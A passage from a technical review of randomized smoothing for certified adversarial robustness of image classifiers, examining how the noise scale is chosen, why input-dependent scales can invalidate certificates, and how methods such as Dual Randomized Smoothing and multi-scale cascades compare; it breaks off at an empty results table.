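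Sun and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed σ: with enough noisy copies, a constant classifier's ACR exceeds any chosen value M. With K equally common classes, the number of copies has to exceed

ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

The printed proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem holds. For ten classes at σ = 1, an ACR of 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies, so nobody will reach it by sampling alone. With σ raised to 2.63, 100,000 copies are enough. The freedom to choose σ is therefore the more important weakness in practice.

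The number of copies can also reverse a ranking. Another of their examples has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier is constant, and the other gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies (0.565 to 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756), and the higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). Beyond 200 copies its ACR is always higher, although it is wrong on half the images and the other classifier is right on all of them.

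ACR gives disproportionate weight to near-unanimous votes. Raising one image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to its radius, which increases ACR as much as taking another image from a wrong answer to a vote share of 78%. To test how much of the reported progress this explains, Sun and colleagues trained networks while deliberately neglecting difficult images. Partway through training, they discarded the images with low vote shares, then showed the network those with large radii more often and searched for noise that would still cause errors. At σ = 1.0, they discarded 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images and still reached an ACR of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. Accuracy at radius 0 was 42.0%, compared with 51.5% for plain training.

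The high score partly reflected a real gain at large radii. At radius 2.5 the same network certified 16.1% of images, compared with 14.2% for CAT-RS and 2.3% for plain training, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. Their lead in ACR is not significant at every scale. At σ = 0.25 it was 0.564 to 0.562, and three repeated runs averaged 0.561.

Choosing the σ with the highest average certified radius (ACR) works poorly on these data. ACR is highest at σ = 1.0, the largest scale tested, for six of the seven training methods, and at σ = 0.5 for plain training. A defender who uses CAT-RS and needs a radius of 0.5 would certify 37.2% of images by choosing σ this way, instead of 58.8%.

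The same rule works less well in regression, where the mean radius usually doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct. Under such a measure, a model that predicted the same value for every input would have an unlimited radius. Zhang and Frank also tested their certificates on estimating people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years. They tried five scales from 0.06 to 0.75 on 100 test images and kept the one with the largest mean certified radius. This selected 0.75, the largest scale tried, for both of their methods and for the older α-smoothing. For their strongest method, the mean radius rose at every step, from 0.126 to 2.152, while the smoothed predictor's error in years got worse.

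On the rotated digits from the same study, two of the three methods did best at σ = 0.06, the smallest value tried, and the third did best at 0.75, the largest. All six selections were at an edge of the range, so the best scale in each case may lie outside it.

### Measuring the distance between classes

Distances between labelled images don't depend on any trained network. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, were:

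| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the usual attack size.

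Yang and colleagues prove that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change shorter than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. After such a change, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classification stays correct. Building the classifier requires knowing every input that belongs to each class, not just the samples in a dataset. They acknowledge that the samples don't cover every possible input, but argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

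The distances in this table don't determine a smoothing scale, because they are ℓ∞ distances and only loosely constrain the ℓ2 distances that a Gaussian certificate uses. For CIFAR-10, a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 is consistent with a smallest ℓ2 distance between 0.212 and 11.8. The lower value applies if the closest images differ in one colour value, and the upper if they differ equally in all 3,072.

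Even the correct ℓ2 distance between classes wouldn't determine σ, because the amount of noise a classifier tolerates also depends on how the classes are arranged. Suppose each of two classes is a single point, and the points are 5 apart. The nearest-class rule puts a flat boundary halfway between them, and smoothing gives an exact certified radius of 2.5 at any scale. If the second class is instead spread over a sphere of radius 5 around the first point, the classes are still 5 apart, but the rule assigns the first class only a ball of radius 2.5. In 3,072 dimensions, that class loses its majority among noisy copies of its point at σ = 0.045. At that scale, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.17.

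Distances between classes limit the radius. If two images with different labels are less than 2r apart, an attacker with a budget of r can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier must be wrong about one of them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses these distances to calculate lower bounds on any classifier's error under ℓ2 attacks, for pairs of classes with 2,000 training images each. The bounds for ℓ∞ attacks are much less informative because the same pairs are so well separated in ℓ∞ distance.

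These limits depend on what is assumed about unsampled inputs. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) replaces each data point with a Gaussian cloud to represent the unseen images around it. Wider clouds make the classes overlap more, which raises the unavoidable error. The width is an assumption about the data, separate from the smoothing noise, and the dataset doesn't determine it either.

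In practice, the difficulty of learning a robust classifier that generalises is probably the tighter constraint. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for the three most robust training methods they tried. Dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the gap for two of them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

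### Choosing and reporting on the same images

A defender who compares five scales on a test set and reports the highest certified accuracy will tend to overstate that scale's accuracy, because the highest score is partly due to chance. If all five scales had a true certified accuracy of 40% and their sampling errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.5 points too high with 500 images and 5.7 points too high with 100. The real bias is smaller because all the scales are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated.

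Each certificate fails with probability at most α when the scale is fixed in advance. If the same votes are used both to choose among five scales and to certify an image, the failure probability for that image can be as high as 5α. Dividing α by five restores the original bound and only slightly lowers the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify, from 3.81σ to 3.76σ. Drawing fresh noise after choosing the scale also restores the bound. Neither method removes the bias from choosing the scale on the same images that are then certified.

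Held-out data removes both. The defender chooses σ on one set of images and certifies another set at that scale only. Park and colleagues follow this practice when they choose among versions of the network that replaces sampling. They make the choice on a held-back tenth of the training targets and keep the final test set for reporting. If there are too few images to split, the defender can widen the margin of error instead. For 1,000 images and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for one scale and 5.1 for five at once.

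Zhang and Frank chose their scales and reported the mean radii on the same 100 images. Reusing the images probably didn't change which scale did best for the ages, where their strongest method's mean radius was 2.152 at σ = 0.75 and 1.520 at the next smaller scale. But the reported radii may be somewhat too high.

### The lower limit comes from the attacker

A defender can use accuracy to set an upper limit on σ. Accuracy on labelled images falls as noise increases, and the defender stops where the loss becomes unacceptable, checking each class separately if possible, because accuracy on some classes collapses long before the average does. The limit also depends on the classifier and on the minimum accuracy the defender chooses. If the defender requires 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the denoised classifier described earlier qualifies at σ = 0.5 with 73%, but the 2019 network, with 66%, does not.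 Once the classifier and minimum accuracy are fixed, clean labelled images are enough to test a scale.

The images and the network alone can't determine the lower limit on σ, because it also depends on how large a change the defender expects. Two defenders could have the same CIFAR-10 images and the same network, but one expects changes of length up to 0.5 and the other up to 1.5. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, the first needs σ of at least 0.13 and the second at least 0.39. Any rule that uses only the images and the network would give both defenders the same σ.

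Both defenders could use the largest scale that meets a minimum accuracy. This rule needs no assumption about the attacker, but it can lose accuracy unnecessarily. With CAT-RS and a minimum accuracy of 60%, it selects σ = 0.5 from the three tested scales. The first defender would then certify 50.5% of images at radius 0.5, whereas σ = 0.25 would certify 58.8%. Whether σ = 0.5 is enough for the second defender still depends on the attacker, who may know σ and adjust the attack to it.

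Data can inform the lower limit if they include examples of the changes to be resisted. Wong and Kolter set the radius of their perturbation set to the length of the longest latent vector among held-out pairs of clean and corrupted images, because they consider a set that is too large safer than one that is too small. For CIFAR-10 this gives a radius of 28, which would need σ = 8.8 with 10,000 noisy copies. Their largest scale, σ = 3.19, already failed to certify anything at a radius of 10.2. The pairs also show corruptions such as fog and blur only as they happened to occur, and an attacker can choose a change outside the collection.

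Knowledge of the system can help as well. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker who can change each of certain network traffic features by up to 0.05. Together, these changes can reach an ℓ2 size of about 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the number of features. The paper acknowledges that its reported radii of 0.05 and 0.15 therefore don't fully cover the assumed attack. Traffic records can show which features vary and by how much, but the budget of 0.05 is an assumption about the attacker.

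Once the defender has stated such an assumption, the data can show that no scale satisfies it. Covering changes of length 4 with 100,000 copies requires a σ of at least 1.05. None of the seven CIFAR-10 training methods exceeds 51.5% accuracy at σ = 1.0, and accuracy has fallen with every increase in σ measured so far. A defender who also requires 60% accuracy would have to draw far more copies, accept a smaller radius or find a better classifier.

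## Why can a certificate fail when the scale depends on the input?

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes that the smoothed classifier uses the same σ everywhere within the radius R. Several early methods instead computed a separate scale σ(x) for each input x, because the best scale differs from image to image. These methods reported clear gains, but σ(x) can vary within the radius, so the certificate can fail.

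### Choosing the scale with the largest radius

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, adjust σ for each input by gradient ascent:

1. Start from the σ used in training.
2. Draw standard Gaussian noise Z and run the network on x + σZ.
3. Use the network's softmax scores in place of the vote shares to estimate the certified radius, and calculate how the estimate changes with σ.
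4. Move σ a small step in the direction that increases the estimate, and repeat.

They then certify the input at the final σ in the usual way, with 100,000 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained on noisy images as Cohen and colleagues did, the best certified accuracy rose from 40.1% to 47.8% at radius 0.5 and from 29.2% to 38.3% at radius 0.75. On ImageNet, it rose from 49.0% to 53.6% at radius 0.5. The networks were the same in each comparison.

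A search can also choose the scale, without a gradient. *Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) searches among sixteen scales between 0.25 and 1.0. It starts from several of them, moves up or down as long as the estimated radius grows, and keeps the scale with the largest estimate. Each estimate uses 500 noisy copies of the input. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average certified radius by 14% for a network trained on noisy images and by 5% and 3% for networks from two stronger training methods. Auto-Noise takes the best of a fixed set of scales, while variational smoothing trains a second network to select the scale.

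Neither the gradient method nor the search can check whether the winning class is correct, because the true label is unknown at prediction time. Súkeník and colleagues used the example of a ball to show that the radius for a wrong class can keep growing with σ, so the result depends on where the procedure stops. Alfarra and colleagues intend to keep the class that wins at the starting scale, but their printed algorithm picks the winner again at every step. On CIFAR-10, their best accuracy at radius 0 fell from 79.9% to 77.2%, so some predictions probably changed.

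### The certificate and the deployed system use different scales

Suppose a defender certifies x at σ(x) = 0.5 and gets a radius of 1. The certificate guarantees that a classifier adding noise of scale 0.5 to every input gives the same answer at x and at any x′ within distance 1 of x. But when the input is x′, the deployed system selects the scale using x′ and may choose 0.3 or 0.8. The certificate doesn't cover its answer at either scale.

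Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius for class 0 grows with σ, so gradient ascent keeps raising σ. At σ = 20, only about one noisy copy in 18,000 lands in the disc, and the radius certified from 100,000 copies is typically about 70, so the certified ball contains the origin.

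If the same procedure starts at σ = 0.25 at the origin, more than 99.9% of the noisy copies land in the disc, so class 1 is the majority class. The radius shrinks as σ grows, so the procedure lowers σ further and the system returns class 1. The certificate for class 0 at (50, 0) covers the origin, yet the deployed system returns class 1 there.

The formula is correct for a constant σ. A classifier that used σ = 20 everywhere would return class 0 at the origin too, because the disc would catch only about 0.1% of the noise. But the input-dependent classifier uses a different σ at the origin. Súkeník and colleagues concede that the example is extreme, but a certificate is supposed to hold for every base classifier.

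A similar fault arises when a system discards some noisy copies, such as those the network is unsure about, and computes the vote shares from the rest. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) give an example in which the label changes at a distance of 0.11, inside the computed radius of 0.19. They also show that counting the discarded copies in the total makes the certificate valid again.

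### Two shells of noise

In high dimensions, a small change in scale can invalidate a certificate. The noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell of radius about σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, this radius is 27.7 at σ = 0.50 and 28.8 at σ = 0.52. The difference of 1.1 is about three times the standard deviation of the noise's length at either scale.

This gap can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Suppose the base classifier returns class A for every point within 28.54 of x and class B for every point further away. At σ = 0.50, 99% of the noisy copies of x lie within that distance, so the smoothed classifier returns A, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of 1.16. At σ = 0.52, only 22% do, so it returns B. If an image arbitrarily close to x has a scale of 0.52, its answer differs from that of x even though it lies within the radius.

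Súkeník and colleagues compare this to a statistical test. Each coordinate of the noise is an observation of σ, so with 3,072 coordinates even a 4% difference in scale is easy to detect. A worst-case base classifier can use the length of the noise to tell which scale the defender chose.

The effect is far stronger for the uniform noise used in ℓ1 certificates, which fills a cube with sides of length 2λ. If λ grows by 0.1% in 3,072 dimensions, only about 5% of the noisy copies still land in the old cube, so a classifier that returns A inside that cube and B outside changes its answer. Alfarra and colleagues also apply their method to this noise and report that certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 rises from 75% to 82%.

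A certificate based on the vote share alone must hold for every base classifier with that share, including one that separates two such shells. Real networks are unlikely to separate them, but the computed radius is still unproven, even if nobody knows of an attack.

### How fast the scale may change

For a constant σ, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary. When x and x′ have different scales, Súkeník and colleagues prove that the worst region for the losing class is a ball, or everything outside a ball, centred on the line through x and x′. From the probabilities of such balls they derive a limit on the difference in scale. Let p be the vote share at x, and let q = σ(x′)²/σ(x)² be less than 1. No certificate based on p alone can cover x′ if

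ln q + 1 − q < 2 ln(1 − p)/d.

The distance between x and x′ doesn't appear in this condition, so moving x′ closer doesn't help. A similar condition applies when x′ has the larger scale. The table gives the smallest ratio σ(x′)/σ(x) that the condition allows. Its last column gives the lower bound on the vote share when all 100,000 noisy copies agree.

| Dataset | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99993 |
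|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet (256 by 256 pixels) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The exact limits are somewhat stricter. For CIFAR-10 at p = 0.99, the smallest permitted ratio is about 0.970 instead of 0.961.

These limits rule out most of what the early methods do. The ratio between the two closest of Chen and colleagues' sixteen scales is 0.968. If two ImageNet photographs within a certified radius of each other have different scales from this list, the certificate is unproven at every vote share in the table. The same is true of many CIFAR-10 images. Choosing the scale by gradient ascent on a few random noise samples doesn't keep neighbouring images' scales within a few per cent of each other either.

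A valid certificate needs a guarantee on how fast σ(x) changes. Súkeník and colleagues call a scale r-semi-elastic if

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖

for all x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the ℓ2 distance. With r = 0.01, for example, moving an image by a distance of 1 can change its scale by at most about 1%.

At a distance R from x, the scale must then lie between σ(x)e^(−rR) and σ(x)e^(rR). Súkeník and colleagues prove that a larger mismatch in scale can only make certification harder, so checking these two extremes is enough. The certified radius is the largest R up to which the winning class has a majority at both extremes.

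When d is large, a simple approximation gives the cost. Moving x by R shifts the noise sideways by R/σ standard deviations. A change of scale moves the shell in or out by about √(2d) × rR standard deviations. These two shifts are at right angles, so their squares add up, and the certified radius is roughly

R ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p)/√(1 + 2dr²σ²).

For CIFAR-10, this gives the following losses relative to the ordinary radius at the same scale and vote share.

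| r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 7% | 21% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 29% | 55% | 75% |

A semi-elastic scale therefore reduces the certified radius only slightly when σ is small and much more when σ is large. Súkeník and colleagues also prove that the radius is never larger than the ordinary one for the same σ(x) and p, so any gain has to come from a better choice of σ(x).

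When r is small, the scale can't vary much between images. Any two CIFAR-10 images are at most √3,072, or 55.4, apart, so with r = 0.01 their scales can differ by a factor of at most 1.74. By comparison, σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0 differ by a factor of four. The restriction is tighter at higher resolution. Distances between images grow as √d, but the σ needed for a comparable certificate does too, which forces r to shrink as 1/d. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the relative difference in scale between two typical images must shrink as 1/√d.

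### A valid design and its gains

Súkeník and colleagues built a scale that satisfies their condition:

σ(x) = σ_b × exp(r(D(x) − m)).

D(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, σ_b is a base scale, and m is a constant. Isolated images are expected to lie far from class boundaries and therefore to tolerate more noise. The scale is r-semi-elastic because D(x) changes by at most the distance x moves.

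With r = 0.01, an image whose average distance is 15 has a scale about 10% larger than one whose average distance is 5. When σ_b was 0.12 or 0.25, the input-dependent scale gave higher certified accuracy than a constant scale equal to σ_b on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The main benefit was that certified accuracy fell less abruptly near the sampling ceiling. At σ_b = 0.5, the results were generally worse than with a constant scale.

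But this comparison favours the new design, because most images had a scale above σ_b. On CIFAR-10, the average was about 5% higher. Súkeník and colleagues therefore repeated the test against a constant scale equal to the average, and the advantage in certified accuracy disappeared even at σ_b = 0.12. The other measurements on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight training runs, were almost identical:

| Base scale | Accuracy, varying σ(x) | Accuracy, constant at the average | Spread across classes, varying σ(x) | Spread across classes, constant at the average |
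|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 85.2% | 85.3% | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 0.25 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 9.9 points | 10.1 points |
| 0.5 | 67.3% | 67.3% | 12.0 points | 12.3 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes. The differences are too small to count as an improvement. On MNIST, accuracy was about 99% in every case.

Súkeník and colleagues suspect that their formula doesn't suit images, because the ℓ2 distance between two images is a poor measure of how different their content is. They also tested it on artificial data, which they acknowledge they designed to favour their method. One class lay in a narrow cone, with the points crowded near its tip, so that isolated points were far from the boundary. In two dimensions, where they could use r = 0.2, accuracy rose from 94.3% to 96.0%. In 400 dimensions they had to reduce r to 0.005, and accuracy stayed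 at 62.3%, although certified radii still improved.

Varying the noise only during training avoids the problem, because the certificate holds however the defender trained the base classifier. In one set of runs on CIFAR-10, training noise that varied four times as fast as the prediction noise reduced the spread across classes from 10.7 to 8.1 points at a base scale of 0.25. At a base scale of 0.5, training noise that varied ten times as fast increased the spread from 15.3 to 23.0 points.

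### Storing certified balls

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that the ordinary certificate doesn't apply to their classifier. Their repair stores every input the system has answered, along with its answer and certified ball. The system then handles each new input in one of three ways:

- If the input lies inside a stored ball with a different answer, it inherits the stored answer, and the system shrinks its own ball to fit inside the stored one.
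- If the input lies outside that ball but the two balls overlap, it keeps its own answer, and the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.
- If the answers agree, the system stores the new ball unchanged.

Storing the certified balls makes the certificates consistent, because every later input inside a stored ball receives the certified class. But it also makes the answers depend on the order of the queries. In the two-dimensional example, a system that receives (50, 0) first stores a ball of radius 70 for class 0. This ball contains the entire disc, so every later input from class 1 is misclassified. If the system receives the origin first, it stores a ball of radius about 0.8 for class 1 and later reduces the ball around (50, 0) to a radius of about 49. An attacker who can submit the first query can therefore choose which of these classifiers everyone else uses.

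The memory also grows with use. A million ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 150 gigabytes uncompressed, and the system has to compare each new input with the stored ones. Two devices with the same network but separate memories can give different answers to the same input, so a certificate from one doesn't hold on the other. Restarting a device with an empty memory has the same effect. Another kind of scheme divides the input space into regions and uses a constant scale in each. Súkeník and colleagues add that this scheme also depends on the order of inputs if it creates the regions as inputs arrive.

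In Alfarra and colleagues' experiments, the memory never had to change an answer or a radius, so their reported gains would be the same without it. They treat the lack of conflicts as reassuring, but a test set is a weak check because its images are far apart and none was chosen to cause a conflict.

Súkeník and colleagues show that this check requires little. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a defender could give every image a radius of 4 or 5 and still expect almost no overlaps. The network that Cohen and colleagues trained at σ = 0.12 classifies 83% of images correctly, so a defender who added a memory to it could claim about 83% certified accuracy at radius 4. The best ordinary certificates described so far cover only 16% of images at radius 2.5. The defender's guarantee would come from the memory, and the radius formula would no longer justify the size of the balls.

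### Noise fixed by the clean input

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that a scale chosen for each input can be sound without a memory. They give every pixel its own noise scale and offset, a fixed amount added along with the noise. Two versions of the method use the same scales and offsets for every image, either from a fixed pattern or learned from the dataset, so the objection about changing scales doesn't apply to them. In the third version, a small network computes the scales and offsets from each image.

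Hong and colleagues recognise this problem in earlier methods. They argue that theirs avoids it because the noise settings depend only on the clean input x and stay the same for every altered version of x during certification. Their theorem guarantees a constant answer around x under these settings. The printed proof mistakenly rescales the image together with the noise, but the error is easy to correct, and the theorem is true for fixed settings.

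The deployed system can't keep the settings fixed in this way. If an attacker changes x to x′, the defender receives only x′, and the network computes new settings from it. Hong and colleagues' prediction procedure also computes the settings from whatever input it receives. Their theorem compares x and x′ under the settings for x, as the ordinary certificate did in the two-dimensional counterexample, so it doesn't cover the system's answer for x′.

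Suppose a network labels x with an undefended classifier, then picks an offset that replaces x with a standard photograph of the predicted class. Nearly all noisy copies then resemble that photograph, so the vote is close to unanimous and the theorem certifies a large radius for every input. But an attacker who fools the undefended classifier also changes which photograph is used, and therefore the final answer, so the system is as easy to attack as the undefended classifier. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the offsets in practice, but their theorem does not require a limit.

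Chen and colleagues had already defended a guarantee of this kind in 2021, which they called "asymmetric robustness". They accept that x and x′ have different scales, and that each certificate describes only the classifier at its own scale. They see no particular benefit in the symmetric guarantee of ordinary smoothing. But a defender who receives an altered input needs that symmetry to conclude that the original would have received the same answer. The certificate at x′ shows only how x would have been classified at the scale chosen for x′, but the system would have used a different scale for x.

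Noise settings from the clean input would work if a trusted device computed them before the attacker could change the image and sent them through a channel the attacker couldn't alter. But such a channel could also carry the image itself, or a digital signature that would reveal any change to it. Without such a channel, the third version's reported certified accuracy doesn't bound the system's accuracy under attack, so it isn't comparable with that of ordinary smoothing.

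## Which adaptive methods keep the guarantee, and what do they gain?

Dual Randomized Smoothing and cascaded smoothing choose a scale for each input without losing the guarantee. They make one classifier useful over a wider range of radii, but a defender who knows the required radius in advance usually does better with a fixed scale. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing keeps the scale fixed and adapts which parts of the image the classifier sees.

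### Certifying the choice of scale

In Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues treat the choice of scale as a classification task of its own. A network called the variance estimator looks at the image and picks one scale from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Since the estimator is itself a classifier, ordinary smoothing can certify its choice:

1. Add noise of a fixed scale σ_e to the input many times, run the estimator on each copy, and take the scale with the most votes. The vote share gives a radius R_σ within which this choice can't change.
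2. Add noise of the chosen scale to the input, run the classifier on each copy, and take the class with the most votes. The vote share gives a radius R_c in the usual way.
3. Return the class with the certified radius min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof takes a few lines. Let x₀ be the certified input and x any input closer to it than both radii. Because x is within R_σ, the estimator picks the same scale for both inputs, so the system classifies x at scale σ(x₀). Because x is within R_c, a classifier that always uses σ(x₀) gives both inputs the same answer. Writing g(x, σ) for the smoothed classifier's answer at scale σ,

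g(x, σ(x)) = g(x, σ(x₀)) = g(x₀, σ(x₀)).

Sampling can overstate either radius. If the chance of overstating each one is at most α/2, the chance of overstating at least one is at most α, even if the two errors are correlated.

Suppose σ_e = 1.0 and the estimator picks a scale of 0.5 for 9,000 of its 10,000 noisy copies. At a failure probability of 0.0005, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.890, so R_σ is 1.23. The classifier then labels 9,800 of 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 as "ship". The lower bound on that vote share is 0.975, so R_c = 0.5 × 1.96 = 0.98, and the system certifies "ship" to a radius of 0.98.

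If only 7,000 copies had voted for the scale of 0.5, R_σ would be 0.48, and the certified radius would fall to 0.48 as well. Beyond that distance, an attacker might switch the scale to 1.0, and the certificate at 0.5 doesn't cover the answer at 1.0.

Splitting α between the estimator and the classifier barely reduces the radius, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with 100,000 copies at σ = 1.0 and a vote share of 0.99. The choice of σ_e matters more. The estimator has a sampling ceiling too, so Sun and colleagues set σ_e no lower than the largest scale on the list. The estimator therefore has to process every image under the heaviest noise, even an image that tolerates very little. The defender also still has to choose a single σ_e for the whole dataset.

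To train the estimator, they certify each training image at every scale on the list, using 100 noisy copies per scale, and give each scale a target weight proportional to exp(radius). For the two invented images described earlier, the weights are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14 for the one that only the middle scale can certify, and 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32 for the one with similar radii at all three scales. Training therefore concentrates on images where the wrong scale would give a much smaller radius. Another term in the training objective rewards the estimator for choosing the same scale on different noisy copies of an image. With this term, the estimator finds the best scale less often, but R_σ limits the certificate on fewer images.

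### Local constancy or a better proof?

For certificates based on a single vote share, Súkeník and colleagues had shown that the scale can vary by only a few per cent within the certified radius. Sun and colleagues say this limit does not apply to their method because their proof uses the Lipschitz property of the scores, as Salman and colleagues' proof does, instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

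The impossibility result doesn't apply to Dual Randomized Smoothing because every input within the certified radius has the same scale, not because of the choice of proof. The result compares two inputs with *different* scales. Súkeník and colleagues note that when the scales are equal, the worst base classifier is the half-space from the ordinary certificate, and they present their framework as one for scales that are not locally constant.

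The short proof above needs a valid certificate for a fixed scale but not the Lipschitz property, so the certificate can come from the Neyman–Pearson proof. The paper's own proof of the version with failure probabilities works the same way. A Lipschitz argument couldn't prove the ordinary certificate for a varying scale, because that certificate can be wrong. In the earlier example with noise shells at σ = 0.50 and 0.52, the smoothed classifier's prediction changes inside the computed radius.

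Local constancy also has a drawback. The listed scales can differ by a factor of four, but the estimator has to switch scales somewhere between an image assigned 0.25 and one assigned 1.0. R_σ shrinks to zero at the switch, so an image close to it gets a certified radius near zero, however stable its class is.

Because the proof requires only a certificate for each fixed choice, the estimator can also choose between different networks. Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with one network for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. They found that replacing both with stronger networks improved the combined system, and they suggest that the same approach could choose between networks that can be certified without sampling.

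### Trying the largest scale first

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses a cascade of smoothing scales that needs no estimator. The cascade starts with the largest scale and takes an ordinary vote. If one class gets more than half of the votes, the cascade returns that class. Otherwise it tries the next smaller scale, and it abstains if no scale produces a majority. One diffusion model removes the noise at every scale.

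Suppose the cascade stops at scale σ_k and returns class A. A nearby input gets the same answer as long as A keeps its majority at σ_k and no other class gains a majority at a larger scale. Let p be A's vote share at σ_k, and let q_j be the largest share of any other class at a larger scale σ_j. The certified radius is the smallest of

σ_kΦ⁻¹(p) and σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q_j) for every larger scale σ_j.

For example, suppose that class A has 90% of the votes at σ = 0.5, and that no class has a majority at σ = 1.0, where A's strongest rival has 35%. The vote at σ = 0.5 allows a radius of 0.64, but the rival could gain a majority at σ = 1.0 after a change of 0.39 to the input, so the certified radius is 0.39. If the rival had 48% of the votes, the certified radius would be 0.05.

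In a cascade, the scale can change within the certified radius. A nearby input may already produce a majority for A at σ = 1.0, and the cascade then stops earlier with the same answer. This doesn't conflict with the limit from Súkeník and colleagues, because that limit applies to certificates based on the vote at one scale, while the cascade also uses the votes at every larger scale.

The paper's appendix restates the theorem with a minimum where there should be a maximum, which would make the radius zero whenever the cascade goes past its largest scale. The appendix also tests three successive scales at failure probabilities of α, α/2 and α/3, which can add up to 1.83α. Testing each at α/3 would keep the total at α and hardly affect the radii.

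A more serious weakness is that the cascade picks the largest scale with a majority, even if a smaller one would give a larger radius. If A has 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0 and 95% at σ = 0.5, the cascade stops at 1.0 and certifies a radius of 0.13, although σ = 0.5 would have given 0.82. Sun and colleagues criticize this rule, which probably explains much of the cascade's weakness at moderate radii.

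A wrong majority at a large scale also ends the search. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary smoothed classifier at σ = 1.0 had no clear majority on 43.8% of images and a wrong majority on 7.6%. The cascade reduced the share of images with no clear majority to 5.0% but nearly doubled the share with a wrong majority, to 14.5%.

Jeong and Shin try to reduce these confident errors by finetuning the diffusion model. When two noisy copies of a training image get the same wrong label, the finetuning pushes one of the two predictions away from that label. This makes wrong votes more likely to split, in which case the cascade moves on. Raising the required majority from 50% to 60% also increased certified accuracy on clean images (radius 0) from 81.1% to 83.9%, but lowered it at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

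Sharing one denoiser across scales seems to reduce the accuracy lost in the cascade. Accuracy fell from 89.5% at σ = 0.25 to 80.5% in the cascade with the shared denoiser, compared with a fall from 87.0% to 70.7% with a separately trained network for each scale. The separate networks were more likely to disagree about the class, and a single wrong majority is enough to stop the search.

### Taking the scale with the largest radius

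Jeong and Shin also describe a system that runs the smoothed classifier at every scale and returns the winning class at the scale with the largest radius. By the Lipschitz property, a class's score σΦ⁻¹(vote share) at each scale changes by at most r when the input moves by r, so its highest score across scales also changes by at most r. The system's certified radius is therefore half the difference between the winner's highest score and the highest score of any other class.

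In the example where the cascade certified a radius of only 0.13, A's highest score is 0.82, from the vote at σ = 0.5. If the best rival's highest score is −0.52, from 30% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the certified radius is 0.67.

But this system has to run every scale for every input, and its smallest scale limits the radius. With 10,000 copies, sampling can't establish that a rival's score at σ = 0.25 is below −0.80, so even if A has a score of 3.0 at σ = 1.0, the certified radius is at most 1.90. Jeong and Shin report that the system often beats their cascade when there are enough noisy copies, but they prefer the cascade because it needs less computation and abstains less often with few copies.

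### Comparison with a fixed scale

Sun and colleagues compared Dual Randomized Smoothing with the cascade and with fixed scales, using 10,000 noisy copies at each scale. "Ready-made" means that they took the denoiser and classifier as they were. For the finetuned versions, they adapted the classifier in Dual Randomized Smoothing to the scales chosen by the estimator, and used Jeong and Shin's finetuned denoiser in the cascade. The fixed scales all use ready-made networks. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, was:

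| System | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
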